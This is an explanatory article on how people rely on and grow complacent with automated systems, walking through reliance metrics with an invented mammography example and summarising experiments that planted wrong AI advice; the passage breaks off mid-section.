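# Human Dependence on Automated Systems and Automation Complacency: How They Are Measured and What Studies Have Found

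## What reliance, dependence and complacency mean

Automation is the use of a machine or program, including an AI system, to do all or part of a task that a person did or could do. For example, an autopilot holds an aircraft's course, a spell-checker looks for misspelled words, and a chatbot drafts a letter. People nearly always keep some role, such as switching the system on, watching it, acting on its advice, and stepping in when it fails. For more than forty years, researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, have examined how well people do this and how it affects them. One worry is that people stop checking a system that is nearly always right and so miss its rare failures. Another is that they lose the ability to do the work themselves, or never acquire it. AI systems that carry out long pieces of work from a single instruction have raised the further question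 of whether machines are becoming less dependent on people.

In everyday speech, people use "trust", "reliance" and "dependence" to mean more or less the same thing, and researchers are not much more consistent. An example helps to distinguish them.

### One doctor and one tool

A doctor reading mammograms, which are X-ray images of the breast, decides whether to recall each woman for further tests. An AI tool marks areas that look suspicious. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) describes how the designers of one such tool meant doctors to use it. The marks direct the doctor's attention but do not give a diagnosis. The doctor judges what each marked area is, and a doctor who has already decided on a recall should not reverse that decision after seeing the marks.

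*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable to it. Reliance is behaviour, such as a doctor acting on a tool's output or leaving part of the search to it. Trust influences reliance but doesn't determine it. A doctor who trusts the tool may skip it because starting it takes more time than it saves, and a doctor who has little trust in it may follow its marks at the end of a long list because there is no time left to look properly. Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the system can do, and they call too much trust overtrust and too little distrust. They use "resolution" to describe how finely trust tracks ability. A doctor's trust has poor resolution if it barely differs between a tool that finds nearly every tumour and one that finds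 half of them.

Over-reliance means following an automated system when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Both terms describe what a person does on a particular occasion.

Dependence is how much worse the doctor would do if the hospital took the tool away. It can't be judged from how the doctor behaves while using the tool, because a doctor who accepts every correct mark might still be able to find the same tumours alone, and one who often disagrees with the tool might do badly without it. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) draw a similar distinction in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*. They define over-reliance as a failure of judgement in a single instance, and overdependence as a lasting pattern of substituting a system's processing for one's own judgement and learning. Either can occur without the other. De Souza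 Santos, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors*, use "dependence" more loosely to mean that a tool has become part of someone's routine because it is useful. By that definition, a programmer who could work just as well without the tool still counts as dependent. A claim that some share of workers "depend on AI" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition the survey used.

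People are complacent when they check an automated system less often than a stated standard requires, so that they miss its failures or catch them late. For example, if a hospital requires doctors to search the whole image, a doctor who looks only where an automated tool has put a mark is complacent by that standard. Without a standard, calling someone complacent is only a criticism, which is one reason some researchers distrust the concept altogether.

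Automation bias is the tendency to let a machine's advice replace one's own search for and weighing of information. It can affect even someone who checks everything. Alberdi and colleagues suggest how this might happen when a doctor reads scans with a tool that marks suspicious areas. Reading alone, a cautious doctor recalls a woman because of a faint, doubtful shadow. With the tool, the same doctor waits for its marks before deciding, sees none, and does not recall her. The doctor still searches the whole image but needs stronger evidence to recall a patient when there is no mark.

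### Omission, commission, misuse and abuse

A tool that marks possible tumours on medical images can miss a tumour or mark something harmless, and each failure can lead to a different human error. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, calls these omission and commission errors. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the automated aid did not detect it. They make a commission error when they follow the aid's instruction or warning without checking it against other information, or even though other information contradicts it. For example, a doctor makes an omission error by overlooking a tumour because the tool did not mark it, and a commission error by recalling a healthy woman because the tool marked a spot, even though earlier images show that the spot has not changed for years.

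Some researchers use "compliance" for acting on a warning and "reliance" only for doing nothing because no warning came. In its wider sense, reliance covers both. Alberdi and colleagues, using the narrower terms, match undue compliance to commission errors and undue reliance to omission errors.

A missed tumour counts as an omission error only if the tool caused the doctor to miss it. Doctors also miss tumours without any tool, so the lack of a mark on a missed tumour is not enough to show this. Even when the tool did cause the miss, the doctor need not have trusted it too much. Alberdi and colleagues describe another way it can happen. If a designer makes the tool more sensitive, it marks more harmless spots, and the doctor spends time explaining these away and searches the rest of the image less well. This can happen even to a doctor who thinks the tool is rather bad.

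Parasuraman and Riley proposed a broader classification in 1997. They defined use as an operator voluntarily switching automation on or off. Misuse is over-reliance, which can lead to monitoring failures or biased decisions. Disuse is neglect, as when operators in some paper mills rejected the automated controllers they had been given, an example Lee and See take from earlier fieldwork. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for how this will affect the performance of the people who have to work with it.

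Disuse commonly begins with false alarms, and even a seemingly good alarm can produce many of them when the condition it detects is rare. If 10 women in every 1,000 screened have cancer, a tool that flags 9 of them and wrongly flags one in ten of the other 990 will flag 108 women, 99 of whom are healthy. A doctor who finds that eleven in twelve flags are false will be tempted to ignore them all, including the nine correct ones. Parasuraman and Riley attribute this problem to how designers balance false alarms against misses, often without considering how rare the condition is.

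Their category of abuse shifts part of the responsibility away from the operator. They argue that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse, and that it tends to make the operator's job a by-product of the automation.

### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a five-page paper about industrial control rooms, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge of University College London examined what happens to people in such by-product jobs. She began with a designer who regards the human operator as unreliable and inefficient and so automates as much of the plant as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, mostly monitoring the system and taking over (or calling someone who can) when it goes wrong.

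Even highly motivated people cannot monitor a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. The system therefore needs an alarm, and somebody then has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators keep a written log does not solve this, since they can write down figures without taking them in. Operators also cannot check the computer's decisions as it makes them, because the owners installed it to decide faster than a person and take more into account. They can only judge whether the results look acceptable, and it is hard to see why that judgement should be trusted if human judgement was not good enough for the task in the first place.

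Taking over is harder still. Someone who runs a plant by hand learns how far to turn a control and when, but loses that skill after spending long enough only watching. If the plant then swings past its target after a correction, it is unclear whether the fault or the correction caused the swing. Knowledge of the plant fades too, because people readily recall what they use often, and they come to understand a plant by acting on it and seeing what follows. The operator also lacks a picture of the plant's present state. Bainbridge observed that manual operators might come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, which an operator responding to an alarm cannot do. And since operators take over only when something is already wrong, they need more skill at that moment than on an ordinary shift.

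Bainbridge suspected that the problem was not yet visible in the automated plants of the day because former manual operators were monitoring them, using skills they had built up before the computers came. Their successors would not have those skills. Training could make up for part of the loss, but no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of. She therefore concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need human intervention, may require the greatest spending on operator training, and she called this perhaps the final irony.

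Much of this argument is reasoned from experience of control rooms, and any one step could be wrong even if the others are right. Studies have to measure how fast skills fade and how badly people monitor. The argument also applies only where someone must still be able to take over. Bainbridge wrote that a plant should shut itself down where doing so is simple and inexpensive. She saw the problem in processes that have to be kept stable, such as an aircraft in flight. For failures that unfold within seconds, she ruled out relying on people. If no reliable automatic response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she held that the plant should not be built.

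Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, extend the argument to AI agents, programs that take many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. Agents are attractive partly because they need less instruction. But someone must still catch serious or irreversible mistakes in output that arrives faster than anyone can properly review it, and the agent has taken over the practice that would prepare a person to do so. This is a position paper, and its argument, like Bainbridge's, depends on human supervision remaining necessary.

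### Two quantities that can move separately

Dependence is how badly people would do without the machine. How much human input the machine needs is a separate question, measured by the human input rate, which is the human time or number of interventions needed per unit of work that the system completes. Familiar machines already show all four combinations of high or low dependence and high or low self-sufficiency, so people do not necessarily grow more dependent as machines grow more self-sufficient.

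| | Machine needs much human input | Machine needs little human input |
|---|---|---|
| **People would do much worse without it** | A calculator, for someone who has forgotten long division | A lift in a forty-storey building |
| **People would manage without it** | A crewed aircraft on autopilot, if the crew is in practice | An AI coding agent doing a routine job for an expert programmer |

A calculator does nothing until someone chooses a sum and enters it, but an adult who last did long division at school would be slow and often wrong without one. Few people mind. Ibrahim and colleagues give the usual defence, which is that calculators are highly reliable, the lost skill is narrow, and errors seldom do much harm. They do not extend that defence to language models, whose use affects reasoning, writing and judgement at once.

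Dependence on a machine reflects people and their circumstances as much as the machine itself. A lift works at the press of a button and needs no other human attention apart from maintenance and the occasional rescue. People on the fortieth floor could hardly do without it. In a two-storey house with stairs, the same lift would need just as little attention, but hardly anyone would miss it.

An airliner on autopilot needs its crew throughout the flight to set the autopilot, watch it and take over if necessary, because the aircraft cannot stop in mid-air. Pilots who often fly by hand would manage without the autopilot. If they let that practice lapse, this case moves up a row in the table, to the situation that worried Bainbridge, in which people can no longer manage without a system that still needs human operators.

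The coding agent, which plans, writes and tests code over many steps, is the hardest to classify. An expert could have done a routine job without it, but would have taken longer. For someone who cannot program, the agent belongs in the same category as the lift. Its human input has two parts, instructing and checking, and the instruction may have shrunk to a sentence or two while the checking may not have shrunk at all. If the programmer accepts the code unread, human time per task falls, and the records look the same as if the agent had become good enough to need no checking. The input people give therefore has to be distinguished from the input the system needs, because only a fall in the input needed would mean that machines are coming to need people less.

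### Why heavy use proves little

De Souza Santos and colleagues say that over-reliance concerns how people evaluate and act on a system's output, not how often they use it. Frequency of use is easy to count, but it doesn't show whether someone is over-reliant or complacent. A doctor who runs the tool on every scan but also searches every image in full is not complacent, while a colleague who opens it once a week and accepts whatever it marks may well be.

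People can also stay active without monitoring a system closely. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a paper on people working with AI agents, points out that a user may keep prompting, reviewing and approving while paying only superficial attention to the details that need human judgement. In a log of the session, that user would appear to be an engaged supervisor.

Measuring dependence also requires a comparison with what the person would have done alone. In *Offloading Score*, Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) use such a comparison to measure reliance as the share of planning, doing and checking that a tool saved the person. Two programmers may finish with similar code even though one handed over the whole job and the other split it up, asked for the pieces and verified each. Whether a large share is appropriate depends on what the person wants from the work. Someone who needs a throwaway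 script by evening has less reason to understand it than someone who must maintain it for years.

People can depend on a system they rarely use, so low use can be a misleading sign of how dependent they are. A sailor who switches on satellite navigation only in fog may use it for a few hours a year but be unable to find the harbour in fog without it.

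## Scoring how a person uses machine advice

A single decision with a known right answer is the easiest case for comparing what people do with a machine's advice and what they would have done without it. Suppose a doctor has to decide whether to recall a woman after a mammogram, and an AI tool gives a verdict of either "recall" or "do not recall". If the tool says "recall" and the doctor correctly recalls her, the final decision alone doesn't show whether the doctor had already found the tumour or would have missed it without the tool.

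### Asking twice

Researchers usually deal with this by having the person answer alone, see the advice, and then keep or change the answer. Psychologists already used this procedure to study how people take advice from one another. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) argued in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* that studies of AI advice need it too. Without a first answer, a researcher cannot tell a person who judged the advice well from one who happened to agree with it.

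The first answer matters just as much when the final answer is wrong. One doctor may have been right without the tool's wrong verdict, while another would have been wrong anyway. If both saw the verdict before answering, their records don't show this difference.

Asking people for an answer both before and after they see the advice has drawbacks. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023) point out in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that many real decisions include no separate first answer, and that people may stick to an answer once they have given it. The procedure also makes automation bias less likely, because people must answer before they see the tool's answer. Doctors may therefore rely on the tool more than their two-step scores suggest when a hospital displays its answer alongside the scan. A hospital that can't collect first answers can have a comparable group of doctors read the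 same scans without the tool. Comparing the groups shows the average effect of the advice, but not which answers it changed.

### One hundred scans

The following invented example has 100 scans, with these first answers:

| | Tool right | Tool wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Doctor right at first** | 58 | 12 |
| **Doctor wrong at first** | 22 | 8 |

Working alone, the doctor gets 70 scans right and the tool gets 80. Each scan has only two possible answers, so the doctor and the tool disagree only when one is right and the other is wrong. That happens on 34 scans, 22 where the tool is right and 12 where the doctor is.

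Three doctors each start with these first answers, and none changes an answer that matches the tool's. Reader A adopts the tool's answer on 11 of the 22 scans where it would help and keeps the right answer on 9 of the 12 where the tool is wrong. Reader B always follows the tool. Reader C adopts the tool's answer on 18 of the 22 and keeps the right answer on 6 of the 12.

| Measure | Calculation | Reader A | Reader B | Reader C |
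|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | right final answers ÷ all cases | 78/100 | 80/100 | 82/100 |
| Agreement fraction | final answers that match the advice ÷ all cases | 80/100 | 100/100 | 90/100 |
| Switch fraction | changes to the advised answer ÷ initial disagreements | 14/34 = 0.41 | 34/34 = 1 | 24/34 = 0.71 |
| Over-reliance rate | final answers that match wrong advice ÷ all wrong advice | 11/20 = 0.55 | 20/20 = 1 | 14/20 = 0.70 |
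| Under-reliance rate | final answers that go against right advice ÷ all right advice | 11/80 = 0.14 | 0/80 = 0 | 4/80 = 0.05 |
| Relative AI reliance (RAIR) | changes from wrong to right ÷ cases where only the AI was right | 11/22 = 0.50 | 22/22 = 1 | 18/22 = 0.82 |
| Relative self-reliance (RSR) | right answers kept ÷ cases where only the person was right | 9/12 = 0.75 | 0/12 = 0 | 6/12 = 0.50 |

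The agreement fraction is easy to misread. A doctor who ignored the tool completely would still agree with it on 66 of the 100 scans. The switch fraction avoids this by counting only cases where the person initially disagreed with the tool, but it counts a change from wrong to right the same as a change from right to wrong. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), an experiment on how an inflated view of one's own ability affects reliance, uses the switch fraction.

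Schemmer and colleagues devised RAIR and RSR to measure those two changes separately. Ideally both equal 1, meaning the person takes every useful correction and resists every harmful one. Both measures leave out cases where the person and machine agree from the start, because an unchanged answer in those cases can't show whether the person relied on the machine or on their own judgment. This can leave very few cases to count. Reader A's RSR of 0.75 is based on 12 scans, with a standard 95% confidence interval of about 0.47 to 0.91.

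When the answer is a number, researchers can use the weight of advice, which is the distance a person moves divided by the distance to the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a doctor judges a tumour to be 20 mm across, sees a tool's estimate of 30 mm and settles on 28 mm. The doctor has moved 8 mm of the 10 mm towards the tool's estimate, so the weight of advice is 0.8. The score would be the same whether the tumour was really 20 mm or 30 mm, so it measures the tool's influence, not whether the doctor used good judgement. For yes-or-no questions, each disagreement scores 1 if the person switches to the machine's answer and 0 if not, and the average is the switch fraction.

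### More over-reliance and better results

Reader C follows the tool on 14 of the 20 scans where it is wrong, and Reader A follows it on 11. C also gives up six right answers while A gives up three, so C over-relies more than A. But C is right on 82 scans and A on only 78, because C accepts seven more useful corrections and only three more mistakes. Training C to behave like A would cut C's over-reliance from 70% to 55%, but C would then get 78 scans right instead of 82.

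This assumes that all errors are equally bad. If C's three extra mistakes were missed cancers and the seven extra corrections only prevented needless recalls, a hospital might reasonably prefer A.

The over-reliance rate also depends on which fraction the researcher uses. Of the 11 wrong verdicts that A accepted, eight matched A's own first answer, so the tool changed A's mind on only three. A researcher could report A's over-reliance as 11 of the tool's 20 wrong verdicts (55%), as 3 of the 12 cases where A was right at first and the tool was wrong (25%), or as 3 of all 34 cases where A's first answer and the tool disagreed (9%). Two published over-reliance rates are comparable only if they use the same fraction.

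Higher accuracy doesn't prove better judgement. Schoeffer and colleagues show that an intervention can improve decisions just by making people follow the machine more often. In the example, a doctor who followed the tool on 14 randomly chosen disagreements would get about 74 scans right on average, and one who followed it on 24 would get about 77. So roughly three of the four points between A and C come from following a fairly good tool more often, and about one comes from choosing better when to follow it.

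The same problem arises in real experiments. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested advice from an AI that combines several kinds of data. With explanations, participants followed right advice or overrode wrong advice more often, by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But they overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without (40.0%), which gives no reason to think the explanations helped them tell good advice from bad.

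Signal detection theory can separate that ability from a general readiness to object. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, use it in a test they are developing to measure how well people work with AI. They score the errors a person corrects together with the true statements the person wrongly changes, since anyone can catch every error by rejecting everything. The resulting measure, d′, is zero for someone who rejects right and wrong advice equally often. On the 34 disagreements, Reader A rejects 75% of the wrong advice and 50% of the right advice, which gives a d′ of 0.67. Reader C rejects 50% and 18%, for a d′ of 0.91. With so few cases, the difference could easily be due to chance.

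### Following too much, or following the wrong advice

Reader A's scores support two opposite conclusions. A and the tool together get 78 scans right, while the tool alone gets 80, which suggests that A follows its advice too little. But A follows 55% of the wrong advice and rejects only 14% of the right advice, which suggests that A follows it too much. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, point to the same contradiction in published research. They attribute it to the usual definition of appropriate reliance, which is following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. This definition doesn't separate how often people follow advice from which advice they follow.

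Their alternative starts from the reliance level, the probability that a person ends up with the AI's answer when it differs from their own. In the example, this is the switch fraction, 0.41 for A and 0.71 for C. They compare it with the level of an ideal decision-maker, who picks whichever of the two answers has the better expected result in each case. People over-rely if their level is above the ideal and under-rely if it is below. Because the level is a rate across many cases, following one piece of wrong advice is not enough to show over-reliance in this sense.

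The calculation needs four scores:

- **The baseline** is the better of always using the person's first answer and always using the AI's, here 80.
- **The ideal score** is what the ideal decision-maker would get.
- **The matched score** is what the ideal decision-maker would get if forced to follow the AI exactly as often as the real person did.
- **The actual score** is what the real person got.

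Guo and colleagues then divide the shortfall into two parts:

reliance loss = (ideal − matched) ÷ (ideal − baseline)

discrimination loss = (matched − actual) ÷ (ideal − baseline)

Reliance loss comes from following the advice too often or too seldom, and discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases. Because the framework works with scores, a researcher can penalize a missed cancer more than a needless recall. Picking the worse answer also lowers the score only slightly when the two answers are almost equally good.

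The result depends heavily on what the ideal decision-maker may know. Guo and colleagues let the decision-maker know the case itself, the two answers, any explanation that comes with the advice, and how often the person and the AI tend to be right on cases of that kind, but not the right answer. Every scan is unique, so nobody can work out how often the tool is right on scans exactly like this one. Guo and colleagues therefore calculate an upper and a lower bound. For the upper bound, they treat each case as its own kind, which in effect gives the ideal decision-maker the right answer. For the lower bound, they group similar cases and use only the success rates within each group.

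The upper bound is 92 correct scans, the score of an ideal decision-maker who settles all 34 disagreements correctly and misses only the eight scans on which doctor and tool are both wrong. Reader A followed the tool 14 times. A perfect chooser limited to 14 would accept 14 of the 22 useful corrections, keep all 12 of the reader's correct answers and score 84. A scored 78, losing eight points by following the tool too seldom and six by choosing badly when to follow it. Reader C followed the tool 24 times. A perfect chooser who had to follow it that often would accept all 22 useful corrections and two harmful ones, and score 90. C scored 82, losing two points by following slightly too often and eight by choosing badly. Dividing these losses by the 12 points between the baseline and the ideal score gives reliance losses of 0.67 for A and 0.17 for C, and discrimination losses of 0.50 for A and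 0.67 for C.

Now suppose the ideal decision-maker knows only whether a scan is sharp or blurred. The tool is right in 20 of the 24 disagreements on sharp scans and in two of the ten on blurred scans. The best policy is to follow the tool on sharp scans and the doctor on blurred ones, which gives 86 right answers.

| What the ideal decision-maker knows | Ideal score | Ideal reliance level | Points A loses through rate / choice | Points C loses through rate / choice |
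|---|---|---|---|---|
| The right answer to every scan | 92 | 22/34 | 8 / 6 | 2 / 8 |
| Whether each scan is sharp or blurred | 86 | 24/34 | 6.7 / 1.3 | 0 / 4 |

C over-relies slightly when judged against the upper bound, but follows the tool exactly as often as an ideal decision-maker whose only clue is image quality. An ideal decision-maker who saw only the two answers would side with the tool every time, because the tool is right in 22 of the 34 disagreements. By that standard C under-relies, yet C's score of 82 beats the "ideal" score of 80, a sign that C used information in the scans that the calculation left out. A reliance loss is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher states what the ideal decision-maker knew.

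A person can also have a low discrimination loss without having good judgement. Reader B always follows the tool, so B makes no case-by-case choices that could be wrong and has no discrimination loss. All of B's shortfall counts as reliance loss.

Guo and colleagues applied the framework to three published experiments, using the upper bound and then checking their conclusions against the lower one. In one of the experiments, people answered law-school admission questions with AI advice. Bansal and others, who ran it, suspected that explanations had not helped because people relied on the AI too much. Participants did follow the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this accounted for little of their loss. Most of it came from following the AI on the wrong questions, which a general warning to trust the AI less would not fix.

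In an experiment by Lai and Tan, participants had to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better at this than people that even an ideal decision-maker gained little from consulting people as well. Tasks like this are poorly suited to finding the benefits of human judgement.

Fogliato and others directly compared the two ways of presenting advice. Some participants saw an AI's estimate of whether a defendant would be re-arrested alongside the question, and others answered once before seeing it. Accuracy did not clearly differ between the groups in the original analysis. In the re-analysis, those who answered first had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss. Asking people to answer both before and after seeing advice may therefore change how they use it, which is what the method is meant to measure.

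The framework covers only a choice between two given answers, so it doesn't apply when people blend their own estimate with the machine's. It also doesn't show whether a person with a high discrimination loss misjudged the AI or themselves.

### What researchers measure in practice

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI advice appropriately. Sixteen reported accuracy, 13 an over-reliance measure, 10 RAIR and nine RSR. Eight reported an under-reliance measure, eight the agreement fraction and eight the switch fraction. Only one used the weight of advice, and the review's appendix prints the formula for that measure with the numerator and denominator swapped. Twenty of the 22 experiments used the two-step design. Four showed the advice from the start, including some that also used two steps.

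The reviewers found three competing views of what appropriate reliance is. Ten studies took what they call the traditional view, which judges over-reliance and under-reliance by the final answer, whatever the person first thought. Another ten took Schemmer and colleagues' "appropriateness" view, which scores only initial disagreements. Two took the "dominance" view, which asks whether the technology's influence made the person's decisions better or worse. The three views label Reader A's 100 scans as follows:

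| First answer → advice → final answer | Scans | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right → right → right | 58 | appropriate reliance | not scored | beneficial reliance |
| wrong → right → right | 11 | appropriate reliance | correct AI reliance | beneficial over-reliance |
| wrong → right → wrong | 11 | under-reliance | incorrect self-reliance | detrimental self-reliance |
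| right → wrong → right | 9 | appropriate reliance | correct self-reliance | beneficial self-reliance |
| right → wrong → wrong | 3 | over-reliance | incorrect AI reliance | detrimental over-reliance |
| wrong → wrong → wrong | 8 | over-reliance | not scored | detrimental reliance |

Under the traditional view, 11 of these scans show over-reliance. Under the dominance view, 14 do, and only three scans appear in both groups. The dominance view even counts accepting a useful correction as over-reliance, provided the result is good. Some researchers add to the appropriateness view the condition that the person and AI together must do better than either alone (*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, 2024). Reader C meets that condition and Reader A does not, although A is better at resisting wrong advice.

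Little of the review's evidence comes from experts. Participants were novices, mostly online crowd workers, in 20 of the 22 studies, and Raees and Papangelis class only two as testing people who knew the field or used such systems. Tasks included classifying birds and judging hotel reviews, and seven studies simulated the AI. Most of the 22 looked at one-off interactions, which reveal little about someone who works with the same tool every day. The formulas would work equally well for radiologists, but radiologists' scores may differ from those typical of these experiments. Most of the measures also need a fixed right answer, which a letter or a business plan written by a chatbot doesn't have.

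### The dependency ratio

Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, propose a single number for how far joint performance rests on the machine:

dependency ratio = performance of the AI alone ÷ performance of person and AI together

They call values below 0.5 human-dominant, 0.5 to 0.8 balanced, and 0.8 to 1.0 AI-dominated with a risk of delegation. Above 1.0, the pair does worse than the AI alone.

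In the example, Reader A has a dependency ratio of 80/78, or 1.03, Reader B has 1.00, and Reader C has 0.98. A has the highest ratio despite overruling the tool most often, and C has a lower ratio than B, who always follows the tool. In Di Santi and Florida's own computer simulation, minimal use of AI likewise produced a higher ratio (1.48) than full delegation (1.00). They explain that a value above 1 indicates ineffective teamwork and warn against reading the ratio as a literal share of the work. The ratio is therefore another measure of joint performance, with higher values meaning worse performance, and the word "dependency" is misleading.

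The bands are also a problem. If the AI alone gets 80% right, the ratio cannot fall below 0.80, even when the pair makes no mistakes. Di Santi and Florida illustrate their formula with a person who scores 0.70 alone, an AI that scores 0.80 and a pair that scores 0.92. These are also the figures for a doctor who settles all 34 disagreements correctly. The ratio is 0.87, which puts this doctor in the "AI-dominated" band.

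The formula's most serious omission is the person's performance without the machine. Two doctors might each get 82 scans right with the tool, while without it one would get 70 and the other 40. Losing the tool would mean 12 fewer correct answers for the first doctor and 42 fewer for the second, yet both would have a dependency ratio of 0.98. Di Santi and Florida recommend reading the ratio alongside other measures, including one that tracks how unaided performance changes over time, which is much closer to what people ordinarily mean by dependence.

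### Choosing a measure

A manager deciding whether a doctor and a tool should work together needs to compare their joint accuracy with the accuracy of each alone, and to weigh how serious each kind of error is. Over-reliance rates are a poor basis for that decision, as Readers A and C show. These rates matter more where a wrong verdict could do grave harm. RSR is also useful in those cases, because it measures how often people keep a right answer when the machine contradicts it.

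A description of how someone handles disagreement with a machine should include both RAIR and RSR, with the number of cases behind each. Either score is easy to maximise alone, because someone who always follows the advice gets a RAIR of 1 and someone who never follows it gets an RSR of 1. Guo and colleagues' two losses are more informative about why a person and machine together fall short, provided that the person's first answers are available and the ideal decision-maker's information is stated. Comparing how well two groups distinguish good advice from bad requires d′, calculated over many more cases than the 34 disagreements here.

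In everyday work, nobody may know the right answer until much later, if ever. Until then, the agreement and switch fractions and the weight of advice are the only measures here that anyone can calculate. They can show, for example, that a department that used to overrule its tool on one scan in ten now never does, but not whether that change is for the worse, since the tool may have improved.

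## Testing whether people catch wrong advice

Everyday use of an automated system may produce too little wrong advice to test whether people catch it. If a hospital's tool is wrong on one scan in a hundred, a doctor has to read about a thousand scans to see ten errors. Researchers therefore often plant errors by choosing in advance which cases will come with wrong advice, then count how often people accept it. Others use mistakes that a real system made.

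### Building the test

The test needs cases with known answers and wrong advice that someone might plausibly believe. Puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test are convenient because each has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. People might accept an AI's suggestion of 10 cents, whereas almost anyone paying attention would reject $40.

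Researchers should choose at random which cases come with wrong advice. If only difficult cases have wrong advice, people will do badly on them whatever advice they get, and the researchers may blame the advice. Tests that use a system's own mistakes have this weakness, since cases the system gets wrong may also be hard for people.

Some participants should work without advice. Suppose people get 70% of cases right with correct advice and 30% with wrong advice. If they would get 50% right alone, the wrong advice lowers their accuracy by 20 points. If they would get 30% right alone, the wrong advice doesn't lower it, and the whole gap exists because correct advice helped them.

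Researchers also have to decide whether to show the advice to everyone or let people ask for it. Steven Shaw, a Wharton School researcher interviewed for Dolan's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds* (2026), recommends a live assistant that people can ignore, because researchers can't tell whether people would have consulted the AI if its answer is printed next to the question. But people who open the assistant may differ from people who don't, so only comparisons of whole groups are fair.

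Payment and expertise also affect whether people check advice. People who earn the same whether they are right or wrong have little reason to check it, and people who know nothing about the subject may be unable to.

Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a user may accept one claim in a chatbot's long answer and reject another, so simply counting accepted and rejected advice works poorly for language models. Graders can instead mark the person's final work against a list of what a good answer contains. Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest recording whether people check sources, which would help distinguish those who never checked from those who checked and were still fooled.

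### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, planted errors in a chatbot's answers to study what they call cognitive surrender, "adopting AI outputs with minimal scrutiny". In their first experiment, 359 people in a university laboratory each worked on seven reflection puzzles; 121 worked alone, and 238 could open a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o beside each puzzle. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer on about half the puzzles, chosen at random, and argue confidently for the tempting wrong answer on the others.

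Participants opened the chat on just over half the puzzles. When they did, they gave the chatbot's answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% if it was wrong. The table shows the percentage of puzzles that people solved in this experiment and in a later one, including puzzles where they didn't open the chat.

| | No AI | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8 | 71.0 | 31.5 |
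| Third experiment, no bonus or feedback | 42.4 | 68.5 | 30.7 |
| Third experiment, bonus and feedback | 64.2 | 81.0 | 45.5 |

In the first experiment, right advice raised accuracy by about 25 points and wrong advice lowered it by about 14. The 79.8% figure makes the harm look much larger because it includes many people who would have chosen the tempting wrong answer without help. If the chatbot made no difference on puzzles where people left it closed, the 14-point drop comes entirely from the 53% of puzzles where they opened it. The chatbot then caused about 27 wrong answers for every 100 times someone consulted it and it was wrong. People gave its wrong answer in about 80 of those 100 cases, and would otherwise have answered correctly in only about a third of those 80.

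The term "surrender" has the same problem. Across all their experiments, Shaw and Nave found that people gave the chatbot's answer in 73.2% of the cases in which they consulted it and it was wrong, and classed these cases as surrender. Someone who thought hard and independently arrived at 10 cents would also be counted. The experiments clearly show that the advice changed answers, but they give only indirect evidence of how little people thought.

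Access to the chatbot also made people more confident, with an average self-rating of 77.0% compared with 65.3% for those working alone, even though about half the chatbot's answers were wrong. Confidence was not clearly lower among people who happened to get more wrong answers from it, which suggests that they mostly didn't notice the errors. People who trusted AI more followed the chatbot's wrong answers more often, and people who did better on a short intelligence test followed them less often. Participants rated their trust only after finishing the puzzles, so the experience may have influenced those ratings.

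In the third experiment, 450 people recruited online could use the chatbot on all but one puzzle. About half of them earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each puzzle they solved, and learned after each puzzle whether they had solved it. Among people who opened the chat, these incentives and feedback raised the share of the chatbot's wrong answers that they rejected from 20.0% to 42.3%. They also followed its right answers slightly more often (92.2%, against 87.6%), so they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

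Shaw and Nave conclude that incentives and feedback reduce surrender without ending it. But the bonus and feedback also made people much better at the puzzle they did alone. With wrong advice, the ordinary group scored 12 points lower than it did alone, and the group with the bonus and feedback scored 19 points lower. Each person did only one puzzle alone, so the difference between those two drops could easily be due to chance, but the results don't suggest that the harm shrank. It is also unclear whether the money or the feedback made people reject more wrong answers, since everyone in that group received both.

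In the second experiment, with 485 people, a 30-second limit cut the share who solved the puzzle without AI from 46.9% to 32.6%. But people who opened the chat followed its wrong answers about as often with the limit (72.3%) as without it (74.6%).

### Doctors given wrong advice

Results from volunteers solving puzzles may apply poorly to professionals doing familiar work. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment published by Dratsch and colleagues in 2023 that tested 27 radiologists on 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to give the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

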